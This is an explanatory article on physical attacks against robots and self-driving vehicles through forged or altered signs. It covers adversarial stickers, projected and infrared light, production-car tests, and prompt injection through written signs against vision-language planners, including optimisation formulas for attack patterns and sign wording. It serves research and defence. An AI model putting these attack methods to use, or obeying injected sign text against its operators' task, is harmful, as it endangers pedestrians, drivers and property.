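# Forged and Altered Signs as Attacks on Robots and Self-Driving Vehicles

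## What do robots and self-driving cars read from their surroundings, and who can change it?

Embodied agents are AI systems that act in the physical world through a robot, drone or vehicle. They take some of their directions from machine-readable signs, which are anything placed or broadcast in the environment for a machine to read, such as road signs, door labels, QR codes and radio beacons. Anyone who can alter or imitate one of these signs may be able to change what the agent does without touching its software.

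A delivery robot arriving at a campus building might find a sign on the door about whether robots may enter. Ohio State University uses 125 Avride robots and had nearly 235,000 robot deliveries to campus-run buildings in the 2025–2026 academic year, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). A campus is what *Make Room for Robots*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls semipublic space, where an institution controls access and sets the rules. Existing signs are mostly meant for people, but *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set for robots, with a shape and colour for each of eight functions, including prohibition and permission.

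So the university decides who may enter, and the robot has only the sign to go by.

### Four routes from sign to action

A sign recogniser is a vision system that learns from examples to detect signs and sort them into fixed classes. It finds the region of a camera frame that looks like a sign, scores that region for every class on its list, and outputs the class with the highest score. This output is a guess based on shapes and colours. A rule in ordinary program code then determines what the robot is permitted to do. For example, a delivery robot might go through a door if the output is "robots allowed" and cancel the delivery if it is "no robots".

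A fixed list of classes also limits the attacker. Nobody can give a recogniser a new written order, because it has no class for one. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about simpler vision systems in general. The attacker can only make the recogniser misclassify an image, for example with stickers, or put up an ordinary sign that belongs to a class on the list.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, has no such list. Some robots now use one to plan what to do. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes ROAM, a system built around OpenAI's gpt-4-vision-preview and run on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Every ten seconds the robot sends the model camera images and a prompt that describes the robot and its task. Because the robot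 can pass a sign in that time, a separate detector looks for signs continuously. When it finds one, the robot stops and sends the model that part of the picture too.

The model replies with labels for what is in view, such as "path" or "grass", and a risk for each between 0 and 1. A second network then estimates, for every pixel, the probability that each label applies. The risk of a pixel is the sum over all labels:

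risk = Σ (value of label × probability of label)

Suppose a pixel is 90% likely to be path and 10% likely to be grass, with a risk of 0.1 for path and 0.5 for grass. The pixel's risk is 0.14. If the model reads a sign saying the path is closed and raises the risk for path to 1.0, the pixel's risk rises to 0.95. The navigation software steers around high-risk ground, so the robot leaves the path. Later steps receive only the number the model produced from the sign, so they cannot check the sign's words.

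In a test by Miki and colleagues on a Zurich campus, a road-work sign made the robot leave a gravel path for the grass, and a second sign brought it back. They ran this course only once per method. In another test, a "DO NOT STEP HERE" sign on a wooden pallet kept the robot on the grass around it. When the researchers put signs on the grass instead, including one that falsely warned of a mine, the robot walked on the pallet. The test showed that the robot can use signs, as intended, but also that a false sign can work as well as a true one.

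Some designs request less information from the model. For example, a delivery robot prompt in *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) requests only the number on a door and a confidence score. Because that score reflects legibility, a neat forged number plate would score very high. Sign reading of any kind is still fairly new in robot navigation, and *SignNav* (March 2026) described it as underexplored.

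Reading free text exposes robots and self-driving cars to prompt injection, a problem already seen in chatbots. Prompt injection means giving a language model text that overrides the instructions it should follow, as UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* explains. Environmental prompt injection uses text or a code in an agent's surroundings, which the agent treats as an instruction. A sign on a door can therefore give an agent an order that the agent's designers never thought of.

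Decoders for printed codes turn a pattern into data by fixed rules, without interpreting what it means. A QR decoder finds the three large corner squares, straightens the image, reads each small square as a 0 or a 1, repairs damaged bits and outputs a string of characters. A fiducial marker is a printed pattern that a robot uses to determine where it is or what it is facing. An AprilTag, a common type, encodes only an identity number. Its decoder compares the pattern with a fixed list of valid ones and uses the tag's known size and apparent shape to calculate the camera's position relative to the tag. The robot then looks up the number in its map and finds, for example, that it is two metres from the east door.

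Data from a printed code becomes a permission when the software acts on the string it decodes or the record it looks up, for example by opening a web address, loading a building's access rules, or applying the rules for its east door. A QR code's error correction can recover data lost to a scratch or stain, but it doesn't protect against a valid code that someone has printed with different contents.

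A radio receiver turns a signal into bits, runs a checksum to catch transmission errors, and splits the result into fields such as sender, time and message. If a beacon at a door broadcasts that robots may enter until six o'clock, a robot has permission to enter once its software accepts the message field. The sender field proves little about who sent the message, because whoever built the transmitter filled in that field too.

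Satellite positioning can indirectly change what a machine treats as permitted. The receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Imitation signals, an attack called GPS spoofing, produce a false position, and the software may then apply the rules for some other place. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts GPS spoofing among the attacks that can lead to unsafe navigation and collisions. One machine can depend on several routes for information at once. The robot that read the road-work sign also had a satellite receiver and reached its vision-language model over a mobile network.

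None of the four routes provides provenance, which is evidence of who issued a sign and whether anyone has changed it since. A pixel records only light, and an unsigned byte shows only that some transmitter sent it. Tying the byte to a particular issuer would require an addition such as a digital signature, a code that the issuer makes with a secret key. Even a sign recogniser that reads every sign correctly would still admit the robot if the sign were forged.

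Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, around this distinction, classifying each attack by the first point where something untrustworthy enters the system. If an attacker corrupts the pixels, the fault lies in perception, and sturdier vision helps. If the attacker puts up real text and the camera reads it correctly, the fault lies in treating that text as an order. False position data and false network messages are separate entry points. Of the 58 attack studies they had collected by August 15, 2026, 29 involved raw sensor data, 10 involved signs and other meaningful objects in the scene, 6 involved networks and outside services, and 4 involved position and other stored facts about the world. A study can appear under more than one heading. These counts reflect what researchers choose to study and provide little evidence of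 which attack is most likely in practice.

### What an attacker can do, and needs to know

An attacker can alter the door sign, for instance by changing one word, or add another sign next to it. They can also remove the sign or cover it with a coat, which takes no knowledge of AI. They can copy a genuine permission from another building and hang it at this door, in which case every mark on the sign is authentic and only the place is wrong. If the robot listens for a beacon, they can transmit their own signal from a parked car.

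Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can only put text where the camera will see it, without touching the vehicle or breaking into its software. The attacker might own the rooftop where a drone is about to land, or might bring a removable display and wipe the message afterwards, leaving no evidence.

Some attacks depend more on knowledge of the system than others. An attacker who knows nothing about it can still tape up a sheet of paper. A better-informed attacker knows the task, and perhaps the prompt. An attacker with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can calculate how each change to the picture would shift the output.

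Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker in the middle position, who lacks the model's weights but knows the task and the prompt and can test signs on the same model beforehand. A passer-by would have much less, but the assumption is plausible because prompts leak and anyone could query GPT-4o, a commercial product and one of the two models they attacked. Having the weights did not significantly improve attacks that used written signs, so keeping the weights secret is weak protection against them.

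### False permission, false prohibition and other wrong results

A false permission is a forged sign that makes an agent treat something as allowed when it is not. For example, a delivery robot might enter a building that is closed to robots. A false prohibition makes the agent stop, avoid or refuse something it should do, such as entering a building to deliver lunch. False permissions are usually worse near machinery or traffic, but a false prohibition takes very little effort per robot. Ohio State has about 1,500 robot deliveries on a typical day, and one sheet of paper on a busy door would affect every robot that reads it.

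Two further results don't involve permission. A robot can go to the wrong destination even though it has located itself correctly, because someone swapped a door number or turned an arrow around. It can also get its own position wrong, which can be harder to notice because each later step may be correct for that false position.

A robot can also make the opposite error and ignore a genuine warning, even when there is no attacker. Miki and colleagues tested two other navigation systems, neither of which could read signs, on their road-work course. One walked into the construction zone and the other hit the barrier. Ignoring all signs protects a robot from forged ones, but it also makes the robot miss every genuine warning sign.

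An experiment by Qian and colleagues shows why it is hard to decide whether a robot should obey a written sign. They told a robot arm (an AgileX PiPER running the model π0.5) to stack cups while a note reading STOP was in its view. The arm followed the spoken instruction and ignored the note. The researchers counted this as correct because nobody had authorised the note. If a technician had put it there because the arm was faulty, ignoring it could have caused an accident, yet the camera image would have been identical.

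Definitions based on outcomes do not fully settle which signs a robot should follow. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) treats a sign as helpful if following it leads to a safe plan, even one that overrides the user's instruction, and as misleading if following it makes the agent depart from the user's intent or break a safety constraint. A genuine "no robots" sign on a door can meet both definitions, because following it keeps the robot safe but prevents it from getting the user's lunch. Whether the robot should follow the sign depends on who put it there. A test of resistance to forged signs is incomplete unless it also measures how often the agent follows genuine ones.

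### Attack success rate, on still images and on the move

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the system does what the attacker wanted. For a set of n images, Burbano and colleagues calculate it as

attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ [output for image i = attacker's target for image i]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline from the same scenes with no attack. On driving images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 2% of the time without a sign and 82% with one. InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights, gave it 33% of the time without a sign and 51% with one, so much of that 51% appears to be the model's ordinary error rate.

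Those results are answers to single pictures, as are the results from the same researchers' small robotic car, although the car test used real paper signs and photographs from the car's own camera. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the right answer was to stop. With a sign on the blocking vehicle, GPT-4o gave the order to drive on in 88% of cases, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL's rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% with one.

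A moving machine sees a sign many times, first small and blurred, then larger and perhaps at an angle, and each action changes the next picture. Whether a forged sign works depends partly on how the machine combines these readings. Suppose the sign fools the model in 30% of frames, independently, and the robot takes ten frames on its way to the door. If a single wrong reading triggers the action, the attack succeeds 97% of the time. If the robot acts only when at least six of the ten readings agree, the attack succeeds about 5% of the time. Real frames resemble one another, so errors cluster and both figures would move back towards 30%. ROAM averages its last three sets of values, so one misreading that put the path's risk at 1.0 instead of 0.1 would raise the average only to 0.4.

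The evidence from moving systems is mixed. Burbano and colleagues tested a drone in AirSim, a flight simulator, where it had to land on either a clear roof or one covered in debris. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but landed among the debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a forged sign. On still images of the landing task, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o had been 73%. Motion therefore doesn't necessarily weaken an attack, though the 92% comes from one pair of roofs and one repeated flight path.

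In their main simulated tests, Qian and colleagues pasted visual cues onto every camera frame. When they instead made the text cards, signs and code tags objects in the simulated scene, the share of correct answers to questions about the cues fell by 17.7 percentage points on average across seven robot models. The rate of completing a task shown on the cue, with no spoken or written instruction from a user, fell by 35.4 points. The researchers suggest that an object can end up hidden, look different from another angle, or get knocked aside by the robot. Success rates from pasted-on signs probably overstate how well a real sign would work.

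A robot may also form the plan an attacker wants but fail to carry it out. It may plan to go through a door and find it locked, or a collision guard may stop it on the threshold. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of trials in which the plan serves the attacker's goal and the share in which the attacker's intended outcome occurs. If a forged sign changes the plan in 80 of 100 trials and the robot gets inside in 50, the planning rate is 80% and the execution rate is 50%.

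## Can stickers, tape or light on a sign mislead machine vision?

Yes, but these attacks have worked far better on research models than on production cars. In 2017, researchers used a few black and white stickers to make a sign recogniser classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. When another team tried similar attacks on four recent cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car failed every time.

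A stop sign with such stickers is a physical adversarial example, a real object altered so that a vision system misreads it but a person usually does not.

### How an attacker computes the pattern

Slightly changing the colour of a few pixels can raise a recogniser's score for a wrong class, and an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which changes raise it most. This is harder to do outdoors because the camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, printers get colours slightly wrong, and the attacker can't change the background.

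Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put all of these problems into one formula. Their program searches for the change δ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

- δ is the change in colour at each pixel of the sign.
- M is a mask, with 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 everywhere else, so M·δ is the sticker alone.
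- ‖ ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily size counts against it. This is the limit on visible change.
- NPS, the non-printability score, is a penalty for colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the sticker, the program multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, so an exactly printable colour adds nothing.
- xᵢ is one picture of the sign, from a set that mixes real photographs at many distances, angles and light levels with copies altered by computer.
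- Tᵢ turns and scales the sticker to match the sign in picture i.
- f is the recogniser, and y* is the class the attacker wants. For a "no robots" sign on a campus door, y* might be "robots allowed".
- J, the loss, measures how far the recogniser's output is from y*.

The program starts with a pattern, calculates which small colour changes would lower the total, makes them, and repeats. Because J is an average over many pictures, a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly. The attacker then prints the final pattern and sticks it on the sign.

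A change can also be too small to work, because printing and filming wipe out faint differences. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) therefore stopped rewarding their program for making the pattern fainter once the change reached a minimum size. Eykholt and colleagues used visible stickers but shaped them like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

### Stickers, logos and trick prints

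Eykholt and colleagues tested their stickers on two networks they had trained. LISA-CNN classified 17 common US signs. With the stickers on a real stop sign, it output "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from phone video shot in a car approaching at up to 20 mph. Without stickers, it classified every frame correctly. GTSRB-CNN, which was trained mostly on German signs, output the attacker's intended label in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the drive-by frames.

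These networks had an easier task than a car's would, because the researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With a looser, partly random crop, the attacks produced the intended class 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. A car also has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection in reply, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to YOLO, a widely used detector that finds objects in a full image.

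Sitawarin and colleagues showed that an attacker can alter company logos and blank coloured discs so that a network classifies them as traffic signs. The attack worked because their network had to assign every image to one of its classes. The researchers drove past printed versions at about 16 km/h with a GoPro behind the windscreen. Among frames in which the system detected a sign, the network assigned the attacker's chosen class in 96.51% for the altered discs and 52.50% for the logos.

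Researchers have also made signs with lenticular printing, the ribbed plastic used for postcards whose picture changes as you tilt them. A driver would see one sign, and a camera at another height would see a different one. In a small indoor test with a phone camera, three such signs changed with the viewing angle as intended. The network correctly identified whichever sign the camera saw, so improving the network would not prevent this attack.

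### Attacks with light

Stickers affect every car that passes and leave evidence behind, whereas light can be switched on for one car and then off again. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) computed a pattern in much the same way and projected it onto a stop sign. They filmed the sign with an iPhone X and ran the video through four networks.

At 120 lux, the light level of a dim lecture hall, three of the networks missed the sign in more than 99% of frames. The fourth, Mask-RCNN, resisted the attack better at short range. The attack was much weaker against two networks at 300 lux, and clearly weaker against the other two by 600 lux. A sunny day is around 18,000 lux, so the attack is better suited to dusk and darkness. In a road test shortly before sunset, the two sign classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77%.

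*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes some simpler attacks. In one experiment, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier mistake a 30 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign. In another, reflective patches were inconspicuous by day and misled sign recognition only when headlights lit them at night.

Infrared light is useful to an attacker because people can't see it, but many camera sensors can unless a filter blocks it. Sato (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, used reflections of an infrared laser. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, used only a torch and a transparent film, which together cost under $50.

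Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put a spinning infrared display in front of signs and tested 12 models with an unfiltered Sony IMX708 sensor. In five runs in an indoor car park, at up to 10 km/h, seven networks misread a 30 km/h sign in 23% to 98% of frames. In the stationary tests, many models misread a sign from 10 metres or more but read it correctly at 5 metres. The detector Faster R-CNN recognised the stop sign throughout seven of its eight test conditions. The display can't spin fast enough for the short exposures cameras use in bright daylight, so this attack also needs low light.

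### What happened on production cars

The best evidence about real vehicles comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four of the following five cars but did not reveal which one they left out: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers reproduced three published sticker attacks meant to hide a sign, including one from Eykholt's group. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers computed the patterns on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns also working on the cars. They drove each car past the signs three times per pattern, at 5 mph, on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the driver a stop sign before passing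 it, or a speed limit sign on passing it.

| Car | Signs it reads | Attack combinations that worked | Kept a sign for 60 seconds after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop, speed limit | 2 of 12 | Yes |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when the patterns were tested on an unfamiliar model. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs, so that car had a real weakness, which the researchers reported to its maker.

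Laboratory scores did not reliably predict which attack would work on the cars. One of the two successes used the method from Eykholt's group, which had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, worked on none of the cars.

The test may overstate the risk in some ways and understate it in others. The cars had a long, clear look at each sign because they drove at 5 mph in bright sun. But the researchers tried only six patterns per type of sign, while an attacker who rented the same model of car could keep trying. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate seems high because it counts every car the five brands sold, which assumes that each brand used the same system in all its cars.

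### Why a car's memory favours false signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed it.

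This means that someone hiding a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, since one correct reading is stored. Someone making a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If the car has m chances to detect the sign, each independent of the others, then

chance that hiding succeeds = hᵐ

chance that a false sign succeeds = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

where h is the success rate of hiding at each chance and a is the success rate of the false sign at each chance.

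If a vision system has 20 independent chances to read a sign, stickers that hide a stop sign 90% of the time at each chance have a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, probability of hiding it all 20 times. A false sign that works only 10% of the time at each chance has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, probability of working at least once.

Independence is a doubtful assumption here too, because successive frames resemble one another. In the car tests, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that errors cluster. If all 20 readings always agreed, hiding a sign would succeed 90% of the time and showing a false one 10%. The true rates probably lie between these and the rates for independent readings.

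The number of chances is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate it as

m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. Over 30 metres at 30 mph, 20 chances would mean storing a sign in about 0.11 seconds. The experiments show only that one second is enough. If the cars need the full second, they get just over two chances, and the figures become 79% for hiding and 21% for the false sign.

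If a single correct reading is enough, an attack can't hide a sign for a whole approach more often than it does at the distance where it works least well, whether or not the readings are independent. Wang and colleagues tested the attack from Eykholt's group on YOLO v2, the model it was designed for. It hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of those between 5 and 10 metres, so it could hide the sign for a whole approach at most about 10% of the time. The formula from Wang and colleagues, averaged over a range of speeds and storage times, gives 6.6%.

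Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. C1 no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds and still resisted all six attacks, while C2, which had the memory, was the only car they fooled.

The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so they calculated the greater danger from false signs rather than observing it. Their baseline runs support the calculation. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in all 15 runs, although the researchers had put these up themselves on a roof with no public road. A false prohibition, such as an unauthorised stop sign, or a false permission, such as a higher speed limit, may therefore need no special pattern. The sign may not need to stay up either, as three of the cars still reacted to a sign a minute after it was gone. This memory is also useful when a lorry blocks the view of a genuine sign.

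### Patches that mislead robots

Much of the recent work targets vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models don't output a sign class, so the loss J measures something about the movement instead. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), the attacker looks for one printed patch, below a set size, that does the most damage on average across many scenes and positions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches that push the robot towards an action the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs either the model's weights or the ability to send it images and instructions and see the actions it outputs.

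Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker could see the robot's whole run in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) instead computed a patch from the first moments of a run and left it unchanged. The patch still significantly reduced the robot's success at its tasks, in simulation and on real robots. Attackers also may not need to know which model a robot uses. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) uses the same patch against models of different designs, and the attacker chooses which object to disrupt by where they place the patch.

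Removing the patch may not undo the harm, because a robot arm that has moved to the wrong place sees a different scene from then on. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) studies these lasting effects.

Things other than signs can also mislead vehicles. Gupta and Passerone describe road posters that made camera systems detect objects that weren't there, and a patch resembling dirt on the road that made a lane-centring system steer left.

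### Which defences help

Adversarial training adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the examples a network learns from. When Sitawarin and colleagues tried it in 2018, the success rate of attacks using altered traffic signs fell from 54.34% to 2.53%. The defence worked less well against altered logos, which were unlike anything in the training set. Their success rate fell from 85.71% to 11.42%. These tests used digital images, and the training used a quick, simple kind of alteration because each pattern robust enough to print took about a minute to compute.

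Lovisotto and colleagues found that adversarial training could stop up to 80% of projected-light attacks, but made the network less accurate at reading unaltered signs. A car that misreads a genuine stop sign is dangerous even without an attacker. For robots, *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes further training against patches that capture the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each part of the image.

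A certified patch defence can prove for some images that no patch up to a set size will change the classifier's answer. One design classifies many small pieces of the image separately and picks the class with the most votes. Suppose there are 100 pieces and a patch of the permitted size can touch at most 12. If "stop" gets 70 votes and the next class gets 20, the patch can at worst change the result to 58 against 32, so the answer is still "stop". If the vote is 50 to 35, the worst case is 38 to 47 and there is no guarantee.

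The guarantee holds only for the kind of attack it assumes, typically a single patch up to a certain size. The stop sign stickers of 2017 were in several places at once, and a projector can light the whole sign. Relying on small pieces of an image can also make the network worse at reading ordinary signs, because each piece contains less information than the whole image.

A simple fix for infrared attacks is to put an infrared filter on the camera. When Kühr and colleagues added one to the same sensor, the attack's success rate on two networks dropped from 100% to zero. Some cameras have no filter so that they work better in the dark. For those, the researchers wrote software that checks for the colour fringe infrared light leaves in the image. It detected 55% to 99% of attacked images, depending on the set-up, with two false alarms in about 27,000 normal ones.

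A system could also ignore any sign it isn't nearly certain about, but a cut-off of 90% confidence, for example, could let good forgeries through and do harm by rejecting real signs. In drive-by tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, the network's average confidence in the attackers' signs was about 95%. One of the networks Kühr and colleagues tested read every genuine stop sign correctly with an average confidence of only 71%, although confidence scores from different networks aren't strictly comparable.

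If a car remembers the signs it has detected, a defence against hiding a sign has to produce only one correct reading before the car reaches it, whereas a defence against false signs has to work every time the car could detect one. None of the defences described here would stop an exact copy of a real sign.

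## Can words on a sign give orders to a robot?

An attacker can use written text on a forged sign to make a robot that plans with a vision-language model do the wrong thing. The attacker needs the model to read the text correctly and act on it, whereas stickers on a stop sign work only if the recogniser misreads it. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls this kind of attack physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism, because the text affects how the model reasons about its task and the attacker never touches the robot's software.

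Burbano and colleagues tested a small robotic car whose way was blocked by another vehicle, which carried a sign telling the car to go on. GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle, quoted the sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but GPT-4o still ordered the car forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Sharper vision would not have helped, and might have made the mistake more likely. Burbano and colleagues think their signs worked better on GPT-4o than on the smaller InternVL2.5 8B because GPT-4o reads text better.

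Besides an order, the text can be a false label on an object or a false claim about a place, and a planner can act on either.

### From false labels to false answers

This line of attack began with CLIP, an image model that learned from 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture into one list of numbers, v, and a phrase into another, t, and scores how well they match:

match = (v · t) / (‖v‖ × ‖t‖)

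Software can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cup" and "a photo of a bottle" and picking the best match. Because it places pictures and words on the same scale, a word written inside a picture can raise the score for that word. Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that a handwritten label stuck to an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named (recounted in Iranmanesh and Liu, *Not What You Asked For*, 2026). Researchers call this a typographic attack. When a later benchmark, SCAM, tested 99 vision-language models with such labels, their accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes a defence that finds the parts of CLIP responsible and suppresses them without retraining, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

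A wrong label can lead a robot to take the wrong action. Iranmanesh and Liu placed stickers around simulated homes, and each sticker bore the name of the object the robot had to fetch. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 runs, and the robot often picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot stored each label in a map of the home, so the error lasted after the sticker was out of view, much as some production cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone.

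That result applies to a narrow set of cases. Of the 1,199 available runs, the researchers counted only the 59 in which they could separate the sticker's effect from the robot's ordinary failures. They had also added CLIP to the robot's vision system. The robot's standard detector doesn't respond to written words, so the stickers would not have affected it.

In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) used text to change a model's answer to a question about a scene. They gave GPT-4o a picture, a question and the correct answer. GPT-4o chose a wrong answer of one to three words and a believable surface for it near the object the question was about, and an image generator drew the words there. In an earlier test on another model, LLaVA-1.5-13b, words worked best when they fitted both the question and the picture.

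Adding text to the picture raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 0.2% to 7.8% when the model had to choose between two names for an object, from 6.6% to 39.0% on commonsense questions, and from 47.1% to 73.4% on questions about driving scenes. The effect was larger on questions that needed judgement, as many of a robot's decisions do, than on questions that could be answered from the picture alone.

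Cao and colleagues also printed their text for four real scenes and photographed it in place. It misled several models, but four demonstrations are too few to establish a success rate. They also designed each text for one known picture and question, while an attacker rarely knows exactly what a moving robot will see.

### How to search for a sign that works from many views

Burbano and colleagues wanted one sign that would work across many views of a scene. Their program looks for the sign π that makes this total as large as possible:

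sum over i of [ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

- Iᵢ is one picture from a set that shows the scene from different positions.
- π is the sign, meaning its wording together with its appearance.
- g pastes the sign into the picture.
- p is the prompt that the robot's designers wrote, and f is the model's answer to the prompt and the picture.
- yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

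The sticker formula from Eykholt and colleagues penalised visible changes, but this one doesn't, because a sign is supposed to be visible. Without the model's weights, the program has to search by trial and error. There are so many possible phrases and colours that the researchers split the search into two stages.

The first stage searches for effective wording. A second language model, GPT-4, receives a summary of the task, the target's prompt, the attacker's goal and a word limit, and generates a short phrase. The program pastes the phrase into the pictures in plain, high-contrast colours and records how often the target gives the answer the attacker wants. It sends this score back to GPT-4, which generates another phrase. The researchers stopped at ten phrases to limit the cost.

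In the second stage, the program uses a technique called the cross-entropy method to search over phrases and colours at the same time. It generates signs more or less at random, tests them, and makes signs like the best ones more likely in the next round. Suppose it tries 100 signs and seven of the best ten have yellow letters. In the simplest version of the method, the next round would use yellow letters 70% of the time. After several rounds, most of the new signs use the kinds of phrases and colours that worked best.

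The formula also allows the program to vary a sign's size, angle and position, but in these experiments it varied only wording and colour. The researchers marked by hand where the attacker could put the sign. A fuller search might have found more effective signs.

### What the signs did to a drone, a car and a tracker

The researchers tested three tasks on still images. In the first, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one for an emergency landing. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM had to choose an action such as braking or turning. In the third, a drone system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police department's patrol car. The landing and tracking images came from a simulator and the driving images from real streets, with the signs added digitally.

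| Task | Model | No sign, new images | With sign, images used in the search | With sign, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL2.5 8B | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 8B | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL2.5 8B | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

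Against GPT-4o, the signs worked almost equally well on images the search had never used, but against InternVL, their success rate fell 26 points in tracking and 14 in landing. The collection had just over a hundred images, so a few unusual scenes could shift these rates.

Designing signs for many views made a large difference. When the researchers designed a separate landing sign for each picture, the success rate against GPT-4o rose to 84.4% on those pictures but fell to 48.4% on new ones. The method from Cao and colleagues, which also works one picture at a time, had a success rate of 6.3% in landing, but 55.7% in driving and 77.0% in tracking.

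Only the signs in the driving task were worded as commands. In the tracking task, the sign put the police department's name on a civilian car. In the landing task, the sign gave false permission to land by labelling the dangerous roof safe. In the moving simulation, a sign of that kind also diverted the drone to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. A defence that looks only for commands would miss the tracking and landing signs.

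The printed signs for the robotic car also worked when placed to the side instead of on the vehicle blocking its way. With the sign to the side, GPT-4o output the command to drive on in 92.5% of cases, compared with 87.8% with the sign on the vehicle and 4.3% with no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 42.1%, 54.3% and 17.4%. An attacker can therefore put the sign next to the road and doesn't need access to the obstacle.

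A few smaller tests, each a single demonstration, suggest that the effect isn't fragile. Signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English each made GPT-4o order a left turn, so passers-by might not understand a sign that the car can read. In another test, GPT-4o followed a forged sign even though a genuine stop sign was also in view.

The researchers also added artificial rain to the new images. GPT-4o's rate stayed at about 72% on the landing task and fell from 91.0% to 80.1% on the tracking task. InternVL's rates rose by about ten points on both. Rain is unlikely to make a sign more effective, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

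### Wording matters more than colour

Burbano and colleagues tested the effects of wording and colour separately. In one version of the attack, they used poorer wording but still searched for the best colours. In the other, they used phrases from the first stage in plain colours such as black and white. The plain signs with better wording succeeded more often in all six combinations of task and model. In the tracking task, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 0% of the time with poor wording and good colours, 86.5% with good wording in plain colours, and 92.0% with both good wording and good colours.

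Colour still mattered in some cases. In the landing task, good wording in plain colours misled GPT-4o only 25.5% of the time, but the colour search raised that to 72.8%. In a driving scene with pedestrians crossing, a one-word sign failed in one set of colours but worked in another. So one failed attempt with a handwritten sign is weak evidence that a robot is safe.

In the driving task, the gap between the two versions was only about eight points for each model. But the "poorer" wording was a random pick from the phrases the first stage had already produced, so wording probably matters more than this test shows.

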